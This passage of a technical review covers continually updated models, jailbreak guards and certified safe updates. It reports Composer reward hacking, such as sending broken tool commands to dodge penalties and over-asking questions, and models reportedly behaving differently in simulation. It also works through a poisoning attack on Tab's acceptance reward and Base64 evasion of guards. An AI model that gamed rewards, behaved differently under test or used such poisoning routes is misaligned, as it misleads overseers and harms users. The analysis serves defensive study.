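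The researchers tested six jailbreak techniques on three main models. After the guard had trained on one example of each technique and its variations, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind, a factor of more than 240. It fell by 93.6% on altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the guard had trained on simpler ciphers. The researchers set the guard's threshold to keep its refusals of harmless prompts at about the same rate as before, so the gain didn't come from blocking more requests of every kind. They also had a language model write text-matching patterns for the known attacks. These patterns worked well on attacks of the same kind but much less well on altered versions, which supports training a guard rather than relying on a list of patterns. Generating more variations for training helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write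 them helped only modestly.

The result depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues assume that a later check will catch it. They also prepared the altered versions in advance, and nobody searched the updated guard for weaknesses, as a real attacker would.

Yang and colleagues tried to automate the noticing. Their guard is a modified GPT-2 with only 137 million weights, and it flags prompts that differ from its training data. The guard turns each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x). From the training prompts, the developers compute the average list μ for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones, along with a matrix Σ that records how much the numbers vary, separately and together. The distance of a new prompt from either average is then:

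distance = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

When each prompt is scored with a single number, the distance is the gap between that score and the average, divided by the standard deviation. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a prompt that scores 80 has a distance of 3. When a prompt is too far from both averages, the system treats it as a possible new attack and updates a LoRA adapter on the guard.

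The flag caught 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The guard reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two update steps, although the slowest case took 38. When the researchers also updated LlamaGuard, it needed a median of four. The small guard also forgot very little. On familiar prompts, it ended with a median F1 score (which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms) of 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard.

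The 96.8% precision would probably be much lower in real traffic, where jailbreaks are rare. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, the figures imply that the system flags about 3% of harmless prompts. In 100,000 real prompts that include 100 jailbreaks, it would then flag about 95 jailbreaks and 3,150 harmless prompts. Training the guard to treat all of these as attacks would teach it to block ordinary users, so a person or a stronger model would still have to check them.

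In *DARWIN* (2026), a program keeps generating new jailbreaks, and a guard trains on them continuously. The guard caught 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. Because the attacks come from the defender's program, hostile users can't directly influence them. But the guard gets no direct training on attacks that the program fails to generate.

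In all of this jailbreak work, the developers update a separate filter and leave the main model frozen. Yang and colleagues give practical reasons for this: retraining the main model is expensive and can make it less capable, and a filter can be far smaller than the model it protects. Updating only the filter also reduces the conflict with the argument for fixed weights. A filter only has to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, so a developer can recheck it much faster than a chatbot, and if an update goes wrong, the main model's own refusals are still there. Large developers seem to have taken this route. According to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses the Rapid Response method in its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections for more capable models, and OpenAI has proposed something similar. None of the jailbreak experiments tests whether a chatbot would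 be safer if its own weights kept learning.

### Attackers who adapt as well

An adaptive defence can look stronger than it is, because researchers designed many standard attacks for fixed models. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine image defences that adjust themselves while processing an input. Seven try to clean up the image before it reaches the classifier, and two adjust the network's internal computation. The attacker knew the classifier's weights and how the defence worked, and could change each colour value in the image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

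Each row of the table shows one defence's accuracy on attacked images, in per cent. The last column shows its computing time relative to the fixed classifier.

| Fixed classifier alone | With defence, as first reported | With defence, retested | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 8× |
| 63.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 46× |
| 59.4 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 407× |
| 53.9 | 57.8 | 52.2 | 2× |
| 49.3 | 52.7 | 43.8 | 40× |
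| 7.7 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 4× |
| 0.0 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 176× |
| 0.0 | 51.0 | 3.7 | 518× |
| 0.0 (changes of at most 2) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 59× |

Five of the classifiers resisted attack fairly well without a defence. Adding one made four of them worse and left the fifth unchanged. The remaining defences improved classifiers that had little or no resistance. One of these defences added 33.7 points, but it took 176 times the computing time and still did worse than a good fixed classifier.

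The defence in the fourth row shows how the original figures could come out too high. Its developers attacked the fixed classifier, then tried the resulting images on the defended one. Their attack software returns the original image when an attack fails, so most of the images they tested were clean. Croce and colleagues instead pushed every image as far towards a wrong answer as the limit allowed. They measured 60.9% accuracy with the old procedure and 52.2% with the new one, below the fixed classifier's 53.9%. They still thought the approach promising, and published advice on how to test it properly.

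Their results are weaker evidence against Goodfellow's proposal than they first appear. The defences they tested adjust to the current input but don't learn from past attacks, so an attacker who finds an image that works can often send it again. Training a guard on last week's jailbreaks makes that harder. But their lesson about testing still applies, and the figures for Rapid Response and AdaptiveGuard are probably too optimistic because nobody had tuned the attacks against the updated guard. Attackers can also poison a guard that learns from attacks, because they write some of its training examples. Huang and colleagues have done this to one with specially written jailbreaks.

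## The case for frequent updates behind release checks

A developer can keep a model current without changing its weights while it serves users. The developer trains a new version on separate machines, using data from recent use. The new version has to pass a release check before it replaces the old one, which the developer saves in case the check missed something. This process is compatible with the case for fixed weights. The dispute is over doing it several times a day, with customers' reactions as the training signal.

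### Current practice

In late 2026 the large developers still release general-purpose models as separate, named versions. Anthropic's newer names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, carry no date and look like pointers to the latest weights, but they still refer to separate versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for its flagship, offers "snapshots" that customers can lock in to keep the model's behaviour consistent. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra under a new name in October 2026. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, from the SpaceX division formerly called xAI, list Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, five or six weeks apart.

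Customers can still get new weights without asking for them. The name grok-voice-latest moved to a new voice model on 14 October, and every application using it switched automatically. When SpaceXSI retires a model, it often sends requests for the old name to the successor. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in the ChatGPT app in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announces a later update that made the model's answers more focused but kept its name. These are all separate releases by the developer, though, and none involves a model learning as it goes.

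Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) reports that the model updates its capabilities every week based on real-world use. xAI's release notes record the model's launch in March 2026 but no weekly updates, so the evidence for it is weak. Even if the report is true, weekly updates are a fast release schedule rather than continuous learning. No general-purpose frontier model appears to update its weights continuously from live use.

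Specialised products go further. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees whose platform collects feedback from a customer's product and automatically retrains an open model on it. Its clients Harvey and Rogo use it to train models for contract analysis and company valuation. The founders say this training is much safer than unsupervised self-improvement because people keep control of it. The best-documented case is Cursor, which has run two such retraining loops in its code editor.

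### Cursor's Tab loop

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. They use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to increase a reward.

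Their simplified example has Tab show a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The result is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward should make no suggestion below that level. Cursor's real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on possible further edits elsewhere in the code.

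To raise the average reward, the training software uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of the log probability of the model's action)

An accepted suggestion changes the weights to make the model more likely to repeat it in that situation. A rejected one has the opposite effect, weighted a third as heavily. The formula holds only if the actions came from the model being trained. After an update, the existing data comes from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh data, which researchers call on-policy data. One round of releasing and collecting takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Because each round of training requires a release, a slow release check also slows learning.

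The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open imitation of the loop. Its editor plug-in records a suggestion as rejected when the user does something else or waits ten seconds. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had a large language model score each suggestion from 0 to 10. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on test examples, overtaking a related model with 32 billion weights, which scored 6.5. Because the training reward and the test score both came from a language model's ratings, the experiment shows that this kind of training can raise the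 score it aims at, but gives little evidence about whether programmers would be happier.

### Cursor's Composer loop

Composer is a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks, reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson and colleagues describe its loop, which works like this:

1. Users work with the current version, and software in the editor turns their reactions into signals.
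2. Cursor collects billions of tokens of this use and converts the signals into rewards.
3. The training software calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. The new version runs through Cursor's test suites, including one called CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version, which then produces the data for the next round.

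A full round takes about five hours. Cursor measured the benefit for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3% less time.

Cursor measured and published these figures itself, without group sizes or margins of error. The first two are close to what the training was trying to improve, since the rewards came from users' reactions. Outsiders can't tell how close, because Cursor keeps the details of its rewards secret. Federico Cassano, the company's research lead on Composer 2, declined to answer when asked about the reward signal in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. None of the three figures measures whether the code is secure.

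Cassano also explained the limits of the loop. It can't build a model from scratch, because people have to want to use the model before it can learn from them. It is also inefficient, because expensive chips sit idle while the system waits for feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped run the training, added that a simulation can try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while a live user gives the model only one attempt. Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle, but Cassano expected to lengthen it later, because feedback takes longer to arrive when the model works on longer tasks. Longer cycles would also leave more time for testing.

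The podcast seems to be the latest detailed account of the loop. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether the loop still runs under the new owner.

### Cheating the reward

Training on live use also taught Composer to exploit mistakes in its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. In one of two examples from Jackson and colleagues, Composer sometimes sent an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. Cursor left these cases out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by sending broken commands when it was likely to fail a task. The policy gradient formula suggests how this could happen. Each failed attempt makes that kind of attempt less likely and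 other actions more likely, and nothing ever lowered the probability of broken commands. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

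Cursor argues that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users complain when their work isn't done, so every attempt at cheating becomes a bug report. This argument has some merit. In The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor admitted that training on artificial tasks caused more reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5. The company found those problems with automated monitoring tools.

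But in Cursor's own examples, users' annoyance didn't correct the model by itself. The broken commands never reached the training data, so complaints about them couldn't affect training, and the model stopped asking too many questions only after staff looked at a chart. The argument also assumes that users can see what is wrong. A programmer may keep code that works but contains a security hole. Composer gets its feedback within about an hour, but the hole might not be found for months, and until then the training loop counts the edit as a success.

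Hostile users are a bigger problem, because the argument relies on their complaints and they have no reason to complain. Suppose Tab sometimes suggests installing a software package that an attacker controls, and honest users accept the suggestion 5% of the time. Under the simplified reward, it earns −0.20 on average, so training suppresses it. Now let attackers make a share a of the requests where the suggestion appears, and always accept it. The acceptance rate becomes:

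0.05(1 − a) + a

This exceeds 25% when a is above about 21%, and training then reinforces the suggestion. Nobody could supply 21% of 400 million daily requests. But honest users might ask about an obscure programming library only 75 times a day, and 20 hostile requests a day would then be enough to reach the threshold.

The calculation makes the attack look easier than it would be in some ways. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, the company may filter out suspicious accounts, and 20 requests have little weight in a batch of millions. The attacker also has to get the model to make the suggestion first, since this training only reinforces things the model has already done. Still, honest users elsewhere don't cancel out the attack, because few of them see the suggestion.

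### Staged rollout

A developer can limit the damage from a bad version by releasing it first to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and widening the release only if errors and complaints don't rise. RLinf recommends starting with users who have volunteered for experiments, then running an A/B test before the full release.

Live trials can catch problems that prepared tests miss. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that existing benchmarks don't capture a model's communication style well, or how much effort it puts into a task, although both matter to users. Cassano said that models can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behave differently there. He gave no measurements, but if he is right, a version could pass its release check and then behave worse with customers.

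How much a trial can detect depends on its size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in how often something happens, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many conversations:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the normal rate. If 10% of conversations normally include a dissatisfied message, a relative change of 3.13%, the size Cursor reported, makes d equal to 0.00313, and each group needs about 147,000 conversations. A busy service can collect that many quickly, so staged rollout is good at finding problems that affect users in general, but it is poor at finding backdoors. If the trigger appears in one conversation in a million, there is only a 14% chance that any of the 147,000 contain it, and one strange answer won't noticeably change the average.

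Staging also conflicts with fast learning, because training needs data from the newest version and only 1% of users produce any during a 1% trial. Tab gets about 33 million requests in two hours, so a trial would get about 333,000, and the gradient estimate would have ten times the random error. A day-long trial would delay about four further Composer versions. A developer can reduce these problems by using larger trials or accepting slightly outdated data, but either choice gives up some safety or some speed.

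Comparing each version with the one before it can also let a long series of small changes pass unnoticed. A developer can guard against this by keeping a small group of users on a much older version and comparing new versions with that one too.

### Saved versions and rollback

If a bad version gets through, the developer can roll back to a saved one, as OpenAI did after the flattering GPT-4o update. Saving and loading versions is fairly easy. Composer 2 has about a trillion weights and takes up about a terabyte. When Cursor and Fireworks trained it in simulation, they had to send new weights to distant data centres every few minutes. Few weights changed in each step, so they could send only the differences, which were about 20 times smaller than the model and were enough to rebuild it exactly. Each server paused for around 30 seconds to load the new weights. At one version every five hours,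 a year's full copies would take up about 1,750 terabytes. Storing only the differences would take about 90 if they were that small, but the live loop makes larger updates, so its differences may be bigger.

Restoring the weights isn't always enough. The developer also has to restore the training algorithm's running averages of past gradients, or the next few training steps will partly continue in the bad direction. Any poisoned data still in the queue will go into the next update unless someone removes it. Rollback also doesn't undo what the bad version has already done, so if it put a security hole in a customer's program, the hole stays there until somebody finds it.

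### Separate adapters for separate customers

Rollback limits how long a bad update lasts. A developer can also limit how many people it reaches by giving each customer a separate adapter and leaving the shared weights fixed. For an input x, one layer of the model then computes:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

W is the large shared block of weights, and A and B are the two thin matrices of one customer's adapter. The server can still multiply W by many customers' inputs at once and then add each customer's small correction, which keeps most of the efficiency of a shared model. In the earlier example, the adapter for a 70-billion-weight model has 280 million weights and takes 0.56 GB. Adapters for 10,000 customers would take 5.6 TB, compared with 1,400 TB for 10,000 full copies of the model.

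Separate adapters protect against leaks as well as poison. With a frozen model, an attacker who wants a company's secrets generally has to get hostile text into a conversation that contains them, and then get the secrets out. If all customers share weights that learn, a secret can enter the model in one company's session and come out in a competitor's. Training on rewards doesn't prevent this. If a coding model completes a line with a password from elsewhere in the file and the programmer accepts it, the policy gradient update makes that password more likely in similar contexts. A single acceptance among millions would change very little, but a company's internal function names might come up thousands of times. A law firm whose contracts help train a shared model would face the same risk. Each customer would have to trust that the developer's filters remove its secrets and that no other customer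 has poisoned the model.

Isolation leaves each adapter with less data. If Tab had a million users with an adapter each, the 33 million requests it receives in two hours would average 33 per user, and each gradient estimate would have about 1,000 times the random error of the shared one. Jackson and colleagues found that even Composer's shared signal needed large batches, so personal adapters would have to learn from much clearer feedback or much more slowly. One adapter per organisation is a compromise, and Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. An employee or a poisoned document could still harm everyone who shared an adapter.

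An adapter also doesn't protect outsiders from the customer who controls it. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, so a customer could try to train the adapter to help write malware. That adapter wouldn't affect other customers, but the malware could harm the people it targets. The developer therefore still has to run safety tests on each adapter, and the number of tests grows with the number of customers.

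### Undoing an old update

A developer who discovers poison immediately can roll back and lose very little. Recovery is harder when the poison is discovered weeks later, after many good updates have been built on top of it. The developer can't simply work out which change the poisoned data caused and subtract it. The one-weight model from the start, with an input of 2 and a right answer of 10, shows why. Let the weight start at 4 and the step size be 0.1. A poisoned example first trains the model towards the answer 2, which lowers the weight by 2.4, and a good example then trains it towards 10.

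| Training history | Final weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good example only | 4.80 | 9.6 |
| Poisoned example, then good example | 4.32 | 8.6 |
| The same, then subtracting the poisoned update | 6.72 | 13.4 |

Subtracting the bad update makes the answer worse than leaving it in. The good example's gradient depended on the weights that the bad update had changed, so training on it had already repaired most of the damage. In a large model, every later update depends on the earlier ones in the same way. In a loop like Cursor's, the training data also depend on the earlier updates, because users were reacting to the poisoned model.

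Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch. One simple method reverses the training step on the bad examples, raising their loss instead of lowering it. Another continues training on good data in the hope that the bad influence fades. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poison, even with a fairly large amount of computation, and the paper concludes that they offered little advantage over retraining. Newer methods may do better, but all of them need a list of the bad examples, and an attacker will try to make those examples look ordinary.

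The dependable repair is to go back to the last clean version and retrain from there. A developer who updates the model every five hours and finds poisoned data after 30 days would have to discard 144 versions. Reusing the month's data with the poison removed would save time, but those data came from the discarded versions. Jackson and colleagues avoid training on another version's data because doing so is harder and more likely to push some behaviours too far. Collecting new data would take another 30 days of live use at the same pace, and customers would meanwhile be using a model that was a month out of date.

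Even so, this takes far less computing than training a new model, provided the developer has a clean version from shortly before the attack. Without one, the developer has to go back further. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, and a Cursor executive quoted by The Indian Express said only about a quarter of the computing spent on the final model had gone into that base. Returning to it would mean repeating the other three quarters. The developer also has to know when the poisoning began, since any version saved after that carries the poison too.

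Separate adapters make the repair much easier. If a customer's data have trained only that customer's adapter, deleting the adapter removes all of the data's influence on the weights, and the developer doesn't need to know which examples were bad. The customer loses everything the adapter had learned, but other customers are unaffected. If the developer merges the adapters into the shared weights, or trains the next shared model on everyone's data, removing the effects of one customer's poisoned data again means going back to an earlier version.

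## The case for updates proved safe in advance

A release check happens after training, so every new version needs another one. A developer could avoid repeating the check by proving, before any new data arrive, that no update can break a stated rule. One method, from Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues' *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), is to compute a region of weights that all meet a specification, then confine later training to that region. This proof concerns the weights themselves. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue that certification must examine either the weights or the update process, because a model can pass standard tests of its answers and still fail badly after one harmless update.

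### What counts as a safe update

The specification consists of a score φ for each case, where lower is better, and a limit δ on the average score. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate, and a δ of 0.05 means that the model must stay at least 95% accurate. Let θ be the current weights, and let M(θ, D′) be the change that a training method M makes to them after seeing new data D′. Then M is a safe update mechanism if:

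average of φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ≤ δ, for every possible dataset D′

The average is over cases from the task the model already does, each with an input x and a right answer y.

"Every possible dataset" includes datasets written by attackers. Certificates against poisoning usually assume a limit on how much of the data an attacker controls, but this definition has no such limit. It does not guarantee good results on the new task, since nobody could guarantee them from arbitrary data. The current model must already meet the specification, because D′ may be empty. A mechanism that never changes the weights is safe by this definition, so the hard part is to leave the model as much room to learn as possible.

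This kind of guarantee would stop small risks from adding up over many updates. It is as good after a thousand updates as after one, provided every update stays inside the same certified region.

### A region of safe weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the method:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The current weights are (2, 0). The specification lists two inputs, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and requires each to score at least 0.5. Both currently score 2.

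The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Suppose w₁ can be anything from 1.25 to 2.75 and w₂ anything from −1.5 to 1.5. To check the box, the software does the model's arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers, a technique called interval bound propagation. For the input (1, −0.5), the first term is at least 1.25 and the second at least −0.75, so the score can't fall below 0.5. The result for (1, 0.5) is the same. This proves that every setting in the box meets the specification, without testing each one.

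No larger box centred on the current weights would meet the requirement. If w₁ can move by a in either direction and w₂ by b, the lowest score on either input is 2 − a − b/2, so a + b/2 can't exceed 1.5. Within that limit, the box's area, 4ab, is greatest when a is 0.75 and b is 1.5.

Now suppose that training on new data produces the weights (0.5, 3). The input (1, −0.5) would then score −1, which breaks the specification. The software projects the weights back into the box by moving each one to the nearest permitted value. This gives (1.25, 1.5), and the input scores 0.5. Projection works the same way however the weights were produced, so a developer can combine it with any training algorithm.

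The box also rules out some safe updates. The weights (4, 1) are safe, since they produce 4.5 and 3.5 for the two inputs, but projection would still pull them back to (2.75, 1). In this example, the full set of safe weights is an open-ended wedge. In a real network, the set's shape is far too complicated to compute, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues settle for a simple shape that fits inside it.

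### Searching for a large box

The output ranges of each layer become the input ranges of the next. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and picks the highest. The software counts a test case as certainly correct only if the lowest possible score for the right answer is higher than the highest possible score for every other answer. The share of cases that pass is the certified accuracy, and every set of weights in the box gets those cases right. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as ordinary inference.

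To find a large box, the software tries to maximise:

size of box + λ × (δ − worst-case average of φ)

The search alternates between resizing the box and adjusting the penalty λ, which rises while the box breaks the limit and falls while the box is within it. To guide small adjustments, the search uses the probability that the model gives to the right answer, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong. The final certificate uses accuracy itself.

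In one test the box kept growing for 1,000 steps, but smaller boxes from early in the run allowed the best learning on the next task. Later growth was mostly in weights that hardly affected the output, while the important weights stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes along the way and project each new update onto whichever box suits it best.

A small sample of the next task's data helped much more. In a digit-recognition test, an ordinary box let the model reach only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used the sample to decide which weights the second task needed, and fixed the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied a lot between runs. The sample can't weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the old task's cases. But developers of a model that learns from live use often won't know what tasks its users will give it next.

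### From test cases to the wider population

A certificate computed on a set of test cases covers only those cases. To extend it to the population they came from, the developer has to subtract a margin for sampling error. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

margin = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

N is the number of test cases and β is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 10,000 cases and 99.9% confidence, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points, so a certified accuracy of 92% on the test cases becomes 90.1% for the population. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 5.9 points.

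The formula requires independent random cases that played no part in choosing the weights or the box. The main text of *Provably Safe Model Updates* specifies held-out cases, but the pseudocode in its appendix uses the same dataset to train the model and to find the box. A developer who followed the pseudocode would get a certificate that holds only for that dataset. Saving many boxes also increases the margin. For 100 boxes certified on the same 10,000 cases, the margin grows to 2.4 points if all the certificates are to hold at once.

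### What the specification leaves out

The proof covers only the inputs the specification lists, and an attacker can choose others instead of drawing at random from the developer's population. In the two-weight model, the specification doesn't list the input (1, −1), whose score falls from 2 before the update to −0.25 at the projected weights (1.25, 1.5). The certificate is still valid, because both listed inputs score at least 0.5.

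An attacker who also writes the training data can do more, by pushing the weights towards whichever corner of the box is most useful. The original weights gave every input of the form (1, t) a score of 2. If t is above 0.83 or below −0.83, some weights in the box give that input a negative score.

A specification that covers more leaves the model less room to learn. If the developer added (1, −1) to the specification, w₂ could move by only 0.75 in either direction, and the box would have half its former area. Adding (1, −10) instead would cut the area to a twentieth.

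An average can also hide failures, even on inputs that do occur in the developer's population. Suppose a guard must catch 95% of harmful requests, and 2% of the harmful requests in the population are in Base64, the encoding that got past LlamaGuard most of the time. After an update, the guard could miss every Base64 request and still meet the requirement, because catching 98% of the rest would give it 96% overall. An attacker who noticed would send only Base64, and the guard would catch none of it. A separate limit for Base64 would prevent this, but only if the developer thought to set one.

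The method gives its strongest guarantees where someone can list every case. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies it to agents that move around small grids, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. An engineer marks every move that could lead into a hole, and the certificate covers every square where such a move exists, so it needs no sampling margin. When the researchers retrained agents for another task, those whose weights were confined to a certified region stayed safe on the original one. Agents trained with a penalty on changing important weights, the approach from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, forgot some of their safe behaviour. The guarantee applies only to the original task, and new hazards would need a new list. For a general-purpose chatbot, nobody has a comparable list of every harmful request and every way to phrase it.

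### Experiments on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). They split each collection's ten classes into five pairs, which the model learned one after another. In the easiest version of the test, the model was told which pair an image came from. In a harder one, it answered the same question throughout, such as whether a digit was odd or even. In the hardest, it had to choose among all the classes it had been trained on so far.

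On Split-MNIST, training could change every weight in a small network. In the easiest of the three versions, all the methods designed to reduce forgetting did well. In the other two, average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the others and retained the first task better in the odd-or-even version. The paper plots the method's certified accuracy as a lower bound on its measured accuracy. In the hardest version, with up to 15,000 old examples to recompute the box, the certified method beat A-GEM, an established method that also uses stored examples.

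For Split-CIFAR10, the researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first pair of classes and then updated only its final classifier, which the main text describes as a single layer and the appendix as a small network. The certified method had higher measured accuracy than its rivals at deciding whether a photograph showed an animal. The minimum accuracy it certified was lower than the accuracy its rivals reached, but the rivals offered no guarantee. Choosing among all the classes remained extremely hard for every method.

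The certified figure is pessimistic partly because it is calculated using the worst weights for each test case separately. In the two-weight model, the worst value of w₂ is −1.5 for one input and 1.5 for the other. No single model can have both values, but the certificate uses the worst value for each input.

The language experiments used five existing models that turn text into a list of numbers. The researchers kept these models frozen and trained a single layer on top of each to recognise hateful comments in a dataset called Jigsaw. They computed a box for that layer, then updated the layer on five other collections, including tweets and messages that use emoji. Accuracy on the new collection was sometimes as good as without the box and sometimes slightly lower, and the certificates guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on Jigsaw. The results were similar for classifiers that learned to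 judge sentiment in English reviews and then in other languages. Their measured accuracy on the new languages was close to that achieved with the weight-change penalty, and occasionally better.

The paper calls these experiments fine-tuning of foundation models, but the language models' own weights never changed, so the experiments are weak evidence about a chatbot that learns. They are more relevant to guards, because a developer could freeze most of a guard and update only its last layer within a certified box.

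### InterContiNet

The idea of a safe box of weights is older. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, gave each task a box inside the previous task's box. Any weights in the innermost box then satisfy the guarantees for all the tasks so far. Their method, InterContiNet, trains the centre of the box in the ordinary way, then shrinks the box until a chosen share of the model's correct answers is certain to stay correct.

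The developer sets that share. In an example with pictures of clothing, the model was 95.3% accurate on the first task. Setting the share at 95% guaranteed an accuracy of at least 90.5% (0.95 × 95.3%) on that task, however many tasks followed. At 5%, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but measured accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout the experiment. Ordinary training data evidently didn't push the weights close to the worst point in the box, but an attacker's data might, so the measured accuracy gives little assurance in a hostile setting.

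The table shows InterContiNet's average accuracy (%) over all five tasks at the end of training. The last column is for a model trained on all the data together.

| Test | Plain training | InterContiNet | Best rival | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pair known | 96.3 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Digits, two shared labels | 64.6 | 77.8 | 84.4 | 99.0 |
| Digits, all ten classes | 19.0 | 40.7 | 49.4 | 98.5 |
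| Photographs, pair known | 64.7 | 72.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Photographs, two shared labels | 69.2 | 69.5 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
| Photographs, all ten classes | 15.6 | 19.1 | 17.4 | 82.7 |

A model with a guarantee against forgetting can still perform poorly overall. On the ten digits, InterContiNet did much better than plain training but got fewer than half the answers right.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet for accepting any box that passes, when a larger one would leave more room to learn. In their tests, its boxes tended to shrink to almost nothing. They point out that it doesn't account for sampling error, and Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they computed its guarantees on training data. In a comparison that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran themselves on two digit tasks, the newer method took 43 seconds, InterContiNet 70 and plain training 16. InterContiNet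 is sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison left out *HINT* (2024), a later variant by Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, because it generates the boxes with a second network whose changes are not strictly limited.

Nested boxes can also run out of room for further learning. Wołczyk and colleagues found that their model could still learn after 20 tasks, but they concede that somebody could in theory construct a dataset that ends learning or causes severe forgetting. If a developer treats each batch of user data as a new task to preserve, hostile users could try to use up the room.

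### Why deep networks are harder

The effects of small weight changes compound from layer to layer. If an input of 1 passes through ten weights in a row, each normally 1 but free to vary by 10%, the output can be anything from 0.35 to 2.6. Each layer widens the range of possible outputs, so the weights must be allowed to vary less in a deeper network to keep the model within its specification.

Interval arithmetic then overstates the range further. Suppose a layer produces a number h between 1 and 3, and a later layer subtracts h from itself. The result is always zero, but the software doesn't record that the two ranges describe the same number, so it calculates a range from −2 to 2. The next layer starts from that exaggerated range.

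Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues concede that their bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider. Because changes to the early layers affect everything after them, the search lets those layers change very little. In a deep enough network they are effectively frozen, and only the last layers can still learn. The method accepts a model of any size in principle, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees for large models take careful design. Anisimov and colleagues mention two more precise bounding methods, CROWN and α/β-CROWN, which need more computation.

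### In-Cell Learning

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps each weight within fixed limits, in a model with 27 billion weights. The method can run at that scale because its limits come from how the model's file stores numbers, so nobody has to calculate how the model behaves within them.

Developers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which takes 4 bits. A block of 64 weights shares a scale, which converts the levels into actual values. If the levels were 0.1 apart, a stored value of 0.5 would stand for everything from 0.45 to 0.55. Liu and colleagues let training move the weight within that range, apart from a safety margin of 1% at each end:

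weight in use = stored value + room × tanh(trained number)

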